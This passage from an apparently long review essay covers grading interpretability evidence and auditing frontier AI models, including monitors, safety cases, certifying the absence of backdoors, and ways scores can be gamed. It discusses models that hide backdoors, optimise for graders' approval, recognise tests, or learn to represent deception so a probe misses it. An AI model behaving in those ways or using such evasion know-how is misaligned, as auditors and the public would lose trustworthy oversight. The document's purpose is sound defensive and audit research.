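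The analogy with GRADE is weak because doctors mainly need to know whether a treatment works and can prescribe it without knowing how. Replicated ablations similarly show that intervening on a network has an effect, but tiers 3 to 5 increasingly concern how that effect comes about. GRADE also usually draws on several studies of the same question. Many circuits have only one study, so reviewers cannot check for disagreement between studies or publication bias.

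Hill wrote for epidemiologists, who often cannot experiment on people. Interpretability researchers can rerun a network as often as they like, which makes experiments easier and some of Hill's other considerations less useful. Temporality, the requirement that a cause precede its effect, rules out almost nothing in a network, because every layer runs before the output. Plausibility is also a poor guide, because interpretability methods have produced plausible findings from random networks.

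### Whether the evidence forms one ladder

A ladder works if claims usually gain one kind of evidence before the next, but a claim can have the later kind without the earlier one. The clearest example is the OR case, where either of two components can produce the behaviour alone. Neither passes the necessity test for tier 2, so neither can reach tier 3, however strong the evidence that it is sufficient. A component that can trigger dangerous behaviour by itself could therefore remain "proposed" because another component can do the same. Grading both components together would solve this, but only if researchers already know about both.

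*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case in mice. Activity in a region on each side of the brain predicts the mouse's next movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, with help from the other. When they silenced both, activity did not recover before the end of the delay. The comparison showed that the two sides are partly redundant, which testing each side separately could have missed.

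Hu and colleagues therefore propose five questions that researchers can take up in any order and return to later:

- Is the neuron, feature or circuit the right thing to study?
- Does the model use the information found there?
- What does the component do, beyond affecting the output?
- How do the components depend on one another?
- What stays the same across training runs and conditions?

This approach suits research better than a ladder does, because the answer to a later question can change the answer to an earlier one. It is less useful to someone who needs a yes or no, because it doesn't set how much evidence is enough.

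A single grade for a whole method can be wrong for some of the claims the method is used to support. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) rates four families of methods on whether their results are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. None meets all three criteria, and probing meets only reproducibility. But a probe can be excellent evidence that a monitor works even when it is poor evidence of a mechanism.

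Mechanistic Validity reduces the loss of information by requiring each verdict to include its strongest evidence, weakest evidence, main gap and scope along with the tier. Those details are more informative than the tier, but people are likely to repeat only the tier.

### Whether sufficiency should outrank necessity

Mechanistic Validity requires necessity for tier 2 and sufficiency for tier 3. Joshi and colleagues do the reverse, placing sufficiency at the level of interventions and necessity at the higher level of counterfactuals. The two schemes define the terms differently, and each ranks a demanding version of one property above an easy version of the other. In Mechanistic Validity, a component is necessary if removing it does more damage than removing a random control, and a circuit is sufficient if it reproduces the behaviour almost alone. Joshi and colleagues call a component sufficient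 if changing it shifts the output on average, and necessary if, for a particular input, the output would have been different without it.

Neither property is logically stronger than the other, as the earlier AND and OR examples show. A claim about all circuits is harder to establish than a claim about one. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) points out that a single example proves that some circuit of a given size is sufficient, whereas proving that no smaller circuit is sufficient requires ruling out every smaller one. To show that a four-head circuit in GPT-2 small is the smallest possible, researchers would have to exclude 487,344 sets of three heads, as well as all smaller sets. The claim that a behaviour cannot occur without a certain component is just as broad, because it means that no circuit lacking that component can produce the behaviour.

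According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once, and typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in behaviour. Whether a circuit reaches tier 3 therefore depends on how much of the behaviour the grader requires it to reproduce. A scale could record separate figures for necessity and sufficiency without ranking them.

### Checklists and false confidence

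Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a "false sense of rigor". They describe an imaginary audit of a medical model in which the prompts, baselines and replication are all sound, but the study measures only the probability of the label "urgent". When the auditors instead compare the scores for "urgent" and "non-urgent", several components that had seemed important have no effect. The study would have passed a checklist that had no item on the choice of metric.

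Their automated checklist uses a language model to check a written explanation of a circuit for evidence on each of ten items. An invented IOI explanation passed eight, failing only the items on repeated training runs and on ties when choosing which parts to remove. Since the tool does not run the experiments, a false report of a control could earn the same mark as a true one.

Careful human-readable grading can also go wrong. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of the IOI circuit correctly applies its rules in keeping the circuit in tier 2, because nobody has tested its specificity and its faithfulness score has no confidence interval. But the page uses 87% both as the share of the behaviour that the circuit reproduces alone and as the loss when researchers remove the circuit. Wang and colleagues' figure is only the share reproduced. It does not imply an equal loss, because removing a circuit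 that reproduces all of the behaviour would cause no loss if the model had a perfect backup. The page also treats it as unknown whether GPT-2 medium uses the same circuit, although earlier studies had found that it does.

*Design Principles* asserts that nobody can game the framework, because more evidence of one kind cannot make up for a lack of another. This rule prevents only one kind of gaming, since a researcher can still get a high specificity ratio by choosing an unrelated task that the ablation is unlikely to affect.

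Different graders may also disagree. When Joshi and colleagues gave seven language models the same 186 claims and codebook, the share of claims labeled overstated ranged from 34% to 66% across models. Even if graders agreed, their grades might not reflect whether the claims are true. Researchers could check this by grading true and false claims about models with planted mechanisms and counting how many false claims reach each tier. Neither Mechanistic Validity nor Lan and colleagues report such a test.

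## What an audit or certificate should require

Developers have little reason to gather the evidence for a higher grade unless a law, a contract or a public promise requires it. The main arrangements for auditing the most capable models are a European code of practice and an American accord, both voluntary. Researchers have proposed scales for how much access auditors should have and how much readers can trust the result.

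### What current arrangements ask for

The European Union's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose AI models comply with the EU AI Act, though artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also comply in other ways. The European Commission was due to begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. The Code's safety chapter applies to models with systemic risk. Developers who sign the Code recognise that they will often have to use at least state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule out the risk.

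According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires developers to try hard to bring out what a model can do, for example by fine-tuning it or giving it tools, and to minimise the chance that it deceives its evaluators. The Code also requires independent external evaluations. The wiki article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions, for developers who cannot appoint a qualified evaluator and for models that are "similarly safe" to one that already complies. Whether a model counts as similarly safe depends partly on comparable benchmark results. These are weak evidence about its internals, because a model with a hidden backdoor can match a clean one on every benchmark.

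External evaluators should get "appropriate" access to the model, but the Code does not define the term. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to the three standards that the Code allows.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | Standard in the Code | Suggested use |
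|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box: prompts and outputs, sometimes with written reasoning | Minimal | Best practice | Minor updates, low-risk models |
| AL2 | Grey-box: limited internals, such as some activations or log-probabilities | Substantial | State of the art | Large gains in capability |
| AL3 | White-box: activations, gradients and fine-tuning | Comprehensive | More innovative | Step changes in capability, or release decisions that depend on the results |

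Charnock and colleagues match grey-box access to the state of the art, but that level can be too low for a claim about mechanism. An evaluator with grey-box access might be able to train a probe but not necessarily to ablate or patch anything.

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which express how much confidence an audit deserves. They recommend AAL-1, which corresponds to the best current practice, as a baseline. AAL-2 is their near-term goal for the leading companies. At this level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's own statements and examine the company as a whole. AAL-3 and AAL-4 are not yet feasible. At AAL-4, auditors could rule out material deception by the company. The levels describe the conditions under which auditors work, not the strength of their findings about mechanism.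 For example, an auditor who has complete access but only trains a probe has only evidence of association.

Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on 29 September 2026. *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (webindia123, 2026) describes its four layers: controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team that checks the controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended, and a board committee that oversees the results. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical controls in place by 31 January 2027. They set no date for the auditors to finish. *White House,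 major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) reports that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord does not define who may act as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. The objection is sound, although Desai runs a firm that sells such assessments. The timetable adds to the problem because companies must hire their auditors a month before they need standards for the controls that the auditors will assess.

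None of these provisions specifies a grade of interpretability evidence. A company could apparently satisfy them with behavioural tests and records of its procedures, so for now developers and auditors have to agree between themselves what evidence about a model's internals an audit includes.

### The case for requiring causal evidence

Sengupta, Seth and Sankarapu (2025), in *Interpretability as Alignment*, want audits, certificates and insurance to rest on causal evidence about a model's internals. They argue that training on human feedback improves outputs but may leave an unsafe internal process intact. A model that optimises for its graders' approval and one that optimises for their aims could pass the same behavioural tests, so an auditor who sees only outputs could not tell them apart.

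One proposal is to design models for inspection from the start. A model would have separable modules and "audit hooks", which keep permanent records of internal states so that an auditor can trace a decision to particular circuits. Certifiers would then repeat standard intervention tests on each new version to confirm that a circuit still behaves as before. Because audit hooks record ordinary runs, even detailed logs show only association, and the causal evidence would have to come from the intervention tests.

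*What AI Governance Needs from Mechanistic Auditing* assigns experts in a field such as medicine to define the safety property, and technical auditors to find and validate the relevant circuit. The auditors must then translate their explanation into the experts' terms, estimate how much it covers, and check that any correction lasts and has no side effects. The paper sets eight requirements and concludes that current methods fail two of them: finding circuits automatically at scale, and translating them faithfully with measured coverage.

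Those two failures are a serious problem for making such evidence compulsory now. Sengupta and colleagues also acknowledge that activation patching does not yet scale to frontier models, and they warn of "explanation theater", meaning compelling accounts that fail under scrutiny. If regulators demanded a full mechanistic explanation today, honest developers could not supply one, and the certificates would go to developers with the most persuasive accounts. The case for requiring limited causal tests is much stronger. Researchers can already run these on large models, for example by removing a direction and measuring what changes.

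### The case for checked performance

*The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that mechanistic evidence is useful but should not determine whether a company may deploy a model. It proposes authorising each use of a model separately, because a model's abilities vary so much between similar tasks. It cites an experiment in which consultants who used AI did better on many tasks, but were 19 percentage points less likely than consultants without it to be right on a task beyond the AI's ability. A hospital or bank could not tell from a circuit diagram of the model whether its own task was within the model's ability.

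They also argue that societies already authorise experts whose thinking nobody can inspect. Surgeons qualify through training, examinations and supervised practice, without anyone having to explain how their brains work. Once qualified, they face monitoring, liability and the possible loss of their licence.

Konrad and colleagues turn this into a measure called Verification Coverage. For a deployment d, each of six components v is 1 if it is present and well documented, and 0 otherwise:

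VC_min(d) = min( v₁(d), v₂(d), …, v₆(d) )

Authorisation to deploy a system requires a defined domain of use, outputs that someone can check, monitoring after release, a named responsible party, a way for affected people to appeal, and set conditions for withdrawing the system. As in Mechanistic Validity's scale, the weakest component determines the result, so a deployment that lacks only monitoring gets no authorisation. The monitoring requirement would matter in practice, since a review of 692 AI medical devices approved in the United States found that only 62 had documents containing a prospective study for monitoring after release.

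Konrad and colleagues cite a clinical study as evidence that understanding does not bring control. It found a 53-point gap between detecting hazards from a model's activations and from its output. The gap shows only that the model did not act on information that a classifier could read. The study also concluded that mechanistic methods could not correct the errors, which supports the argument more directly, but only for one setting.

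The comparison with surgeons is weakest for the risks that matter most to safety auditors. A licensing board can learn from the outcomes of many operations, and a bad surgeon harms a limited number of patients before losing their licence. Monitoring and revocation offer much less protection if a model behaves well until it can do large and irreversible damage. Behavioural checks are also less reliable if the model can distinguish tests from real use. In a study that Konrad and colleagues cite, Gemini 2.5 Pro did this with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people.

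They concede that internal inspection is plausibly the most direct way to detect deceptive objectives, and that mechanistic evidence is necessary wherever it is the only reliable signal. The remaining dispute is over how often that is so. A hospital can check a model that reads medical scans by comparing its output with later diagnoses, and needs little other evidence. There is no comparable way to check a claim that an agent has no hidden objective.

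### Internal evidence as part of a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. Operators of nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms have long had to write them. For an AI agent that repairs customers' software, the top claim might be that the agent will not attack other computer systems. The developer could support this with tests that try to provoke an attack, limits on the agent's network access, and a monitor that stops suspicious actions.

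Internal evidence would support particular steps in this argument. For example, if the agent never attacked anything in testing, a critic could object that it behaved well only because it recognised the tests. The developer could respond by intervening on the agent's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, and showing that it still behaves well. An auditor can then ask what would happen if that step were wrong. If the network limits would still prevent an attack, weaker internal evidence may be enough.

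Some interpretability researchers favour this approach because they doubt that any method will be highly reliable on its own. Interpretability tools miss features, and a capable model might learn to compute in ways these tools can't detect. Behavioural tests have equally serious faults, so it would be unfair to demand near certainty only from interpretability. An imperfect method still helps if it catches cases the others miss.

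How much a probe adds to transcript review depends on how many attacks both miss. Suppose the review misses 20 of 100 planted attacks and the probe also misses 20. If the misses are independent, about 4 attacks escape both methods, but if the probe misses the same 20 as the review, it adds nothing. Multiplying the two miss rates in a safety case, without testing both methods on the same attacks, could therefore understate the risk fivefold.

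This seems the most defensible of the three views because it requires causal evidence only for steps that need it. The auditor still has to decide how much evidence each step needs.

### Matching evidence to the claim

The next table suggests the minimum evidence for each kind of claim. A developer whose evidence falls short of the minimum should make a weaker claim. Meeting the minimum makes a claim worth considering but does not prove it.

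| Claim | Least evidence that could support it | Access the auditor needs | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor detects a behaviour | Error rates at the threshold in use, on new data that resemble real use | Reading activations | New kinds of case, or an update to the model |
| Information is present at a site | A probe that beats guessing and a control task on held-out data | Reading activations | The probe reads something correlated with the property |
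| A component matters for a behaviour | Ablation or patching, compared with random changes of the same size and with effects on other behaviours | Changing activations | Backups hide the effect, or general damage imitates it |
| A component represents a named concept | Interventions in both directions, plus a test that separates the concept from its closest rival | Changing activations | The rival concept has the same effects |
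| The model follows a certain algorithm | Swaps on new inputs with a restricted map, checks of intermediate values, and the same search on an untrained network | Changing activations; an untrained copy | Another algorithm passes too |
| Two models share a mechanism | Interventions with matching effects in both models, and controls that break the match | Changing activations in both models | The models hold the same information but use it differently |
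| A dangerous property is absent | A search with a known detection rate, plus determined attempts to bring the property out | Changing activations and weights; training data and earlier versions | The search is worse at finding natural cases than planted ones |

The access column separates reading activations from changing them because a developer can grant one without the other. If an auditor can only read activations, the certificate should not go beyond the first two rows. If the developer offers its own intervention results, the auditor should identify them as the developer's evidence.

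A similarity score alone is not enough for any row. It can suggest that two models carry the same information, which a probe can then test for a particular property.

One sentence in a developer's report may contain several of these claims. For example, an auditor can divide "the model has a refusal mechanism that prevents it from helping with cyberattacks" into the claims that the model refuses such requests, that some direction in its activations causes the refusals, and that no request gets around that direction. Prompts can test the first claim. To test the second, the auditor removes the direction and checks that refusals fall much more than after removing random directions, and that the model can still write and reason. The word "prevents" makes the third a claim of absence, because it covers every prompt an attacker might invent. The auditor could leave that word out and certify only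 that removing the direction reduced refusals on the tested prompts.

For the fourth row, the certificate should use the developer's label only after someone has distinguished the concept from its closest alternative, as in the earlier example of being tested and being watched. Until then, it should describe the component's effect.

### Why absence is harder to certify

One good example can establish that a property is present. If an auditor finds a phrase that makes the unmodified model insert vulnerabilities into code, the auditor can be sure the model has a backdoor without understanding the circuit. The reassurance from a failed search depends mostly on the search's detection rate.

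Let p be the probability, before the search, that the model has the property. Let s be the share of affected models in which the search finds it, and f the share of clean models in which it wrongly reports it. After a search that finds nothing, the probability that the property is present is

P(present | nothing found) = p(1 − s) / ( p(1 − s) + (1 − p)(1 − f) )

Suppose p is 10% and f is 5%.

| Detection rate s | Probability after nothing found | Probability after a positive finding |
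|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 67% |
| 30% | 7.6% | 40% |

With a detection rate of 30%, finding nothing hardly changes the original 10%. A positive finding still raises it to 40%, and the auditor can then try to reproduce the behaviour. A poor search can therefore be worth running for what it might find, even if finding nothing gives almost no grounds for a certificate.

Measuring s takes many models with planted behaviours. A method would have to succeed on 59 independently built models in a row to show with 95% confidence that it finds at least 95% of such behaviours, because a method that finds exactly 95% would have a 4.8% chance (0.95⁵⁹) of succeeding on all 59. Many audits with planted objectives have used only one or a few models. Even 59 successes would establish the rate only for behaviours like the planted ones.

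Charnock and colleagues expect access to a model's internals to reduce false negatives, since evaluators who can see activations can search for weaknesses more effectively than those who can only send prompts. Evaluators who can fine-tune the model can also test a developer's claim to have removed some knowledge from it. If a little training on harmless material brings the knowledge back, the developer had only suppressed it.

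A certificate can still honestly report a search that found nothing. It would list the behaviours the auditor looked for, the parts of the model examined, and how many planted examples the same method found and missed. This is more informative than stating that the model "shows no evidence of deception", which would also be true if the auditor had not searched.

### Cost and confidentiality

External evaluators often lack the time for intervention tests. Charnock and colleagues note that Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5. Evaluations of more than 20 business days let evaluators design and debug tests, but they take up the developer's staff time and may delay a release.

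Searching accounts for much of the computing, as Asiaee's sample-size formula shows. Estimating the effect of one chosen component to within 0.05 takes 738 runs. If the auditor tests 10,000 components and wants the same confidence in all the results together, each needs 2,580 runs, or 25.8 million in total. The developer can instead do the search on one set of prompts and name a component, which the auditor then tests with 738 runs on new prompts. Because the prompts are new, chance results in the developer's search don't bias the auditor's test. This works for claims that something is present, but a developer's search can't replace the auditor's for claims that something is absent.

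Desai warns that expensive assessments could shut out smaller developers. Basing the required evidence on the claim being made would reduce this problem. A company that says only that its monitor catches 90% of attacks would have to show its error rates, while a company that advertises a model with "no deceptive objectives" would need a much more expensive assessment.

Confidentiality is a more serious obstacle to white-box access. Someone with access to the weights can steal the model or tamper with it, and even log-probabilities can reveal details of its architecture. Evaluators who fine-tune a model or study its safety filters may learn how to bypass them. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks with temporary accounts, logs of what evaluators do, confidentiality agreements and secure rooms on site.

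An auditor could run an intervention without a copy of the weights by using a controlled interface. The auditor would specify a prompt, a layer and a change to the activations, and receive only the resulting output. The auditor must then trust that the interface runs the released model and applies the change correctly. Edits with known results can test part of this. Adding zero to the activations should leave the output unchanged, and replacing all the activations at one layer with those from another prompt should produce the other prompt's output. These checks would catch mistakes, but a developer could still deliberately connect the interface to a different model. Ruling that out requires the kind of assurance that Brundage and colleagues consider not yet feasible.

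### Favourable tests and adjustable scores

A developer who knows the model better than the auditor does can choose the test that makes the model look best. Miller and colleagues showed that small changes in procedure moved the same circuit's faithfulness from below 0% to above 100%. A false claim can also pass by chance. If it has a 5% chance of passing any one test, and a developer tries 20 independent tests, the chance that it passes at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

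Preregistration limits this choice. Before anyone runs the confirming test, the developer and auditor would deposit with a third party:

1. the exact claim, and the version of the model it concerns;
2. the component, the intervention and the measure of its effect;
3. the population from which the auditor will draw prompts, but not the prompts themselves;
4. the threshold, the number of runs and the rule for stopping;
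5. the result that would count against the claim.

Even when a test is registered, the auditor has to choose new prompts for it, because the developer may have privately run the same test many times before registering it. Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to define their own metrics and criteria, and propose standard terms of engagement that would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. Desai adds that a firm that helped design a control should not judge it without scrutiny.

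Null controls guard against a test that accepts almost anything. The auditor could mix false candidates with the developer's real one, such as random directions, maps fitted to shuffled data and components chosen for another behaviour, and have someone score the results without knowing which is which. The intervention test for maps between models rejected all 35 of its null controls, but even if the controls had been independent, that result would be compatible with a false acceptance rate of up to 8%. Rejecting 59 out of 59 would lower that limit to 5%. If the claim concerns a particular computation, the auditor needs a control like Quirke's same-operation prompts as well as random candidates.

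Developers could change a model's CKA score, or its result on a necessity test, without changing its behaviour. Suppose one neuron is responsible for a dangerous behaviour. The developer replaces it with ten copies, each with the same incoming weights and a tenth of the outgoing weights. Their contributions add up to the original neuron's, so the model gives the same output on every input. If the behaviour weakens in proportion to the missing signal, removing any one copy weakens it by only 10%. An auditor who ignored effects below 20% would find no neuron responsible.

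Removing the direction along which all ten copies write would expose this trick. Before adopting a score, auditors could split neurons or rescale a layer in a test model without changing any output. If the score changes, a certificate should not depend on a fixed threshold for it.

Training against a known test is harder to detect. If a developer keeps training a model until a particular probe no longer detects deception, the model may have stopped deceiving, or it may now represent deception in a form that the probe misses. The auditor should fit a new probe after training ends and test the behaviour directly. Keeping the test examples secret until the developer has fixed the weights also helps. Brundage and colleagues want audits to be both reproducible and protected against gaming. An auditor can achieve both by publishing the method before the audit and, where safe, releasing the examples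 afterwards.

Independent replication can catch errors that survive these precautions, such as faulty code or an unrepresentative set of prompts. The second team needs its own code and prompts, and preferably another method of ablation. It also needs access to the same version of the model, and Charnock and colleagues recommend that this access continue even after the developer has replaced that version. Replication does not help to choose between two explanations that predict the same results, as the group-operation dispute showed. In such cases, the second team has to look for an experiment for which they predict different results.

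Few developers will pay for two complete audits. Brundage and colleagues propose a non-profit "auditor of auditors", which would need government approval for its standards and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. Such a body could rerun a random sample of the registered tests, which would cost less and still give every auditor a reason to be careful.

A certificate should also state when it expires. Brundage and colleagues want findings to lapse automatically when an assumption behind them no longer holds. For a monitor, any update to the model could trigger expiry, because thresholds can fail even when the probe still ranks cases correctly. For a causal claim, the developer could rerun the registered intervention on the new version, using fresh prompts chosen by the auditor, and keep the certificate only if the effect remains.
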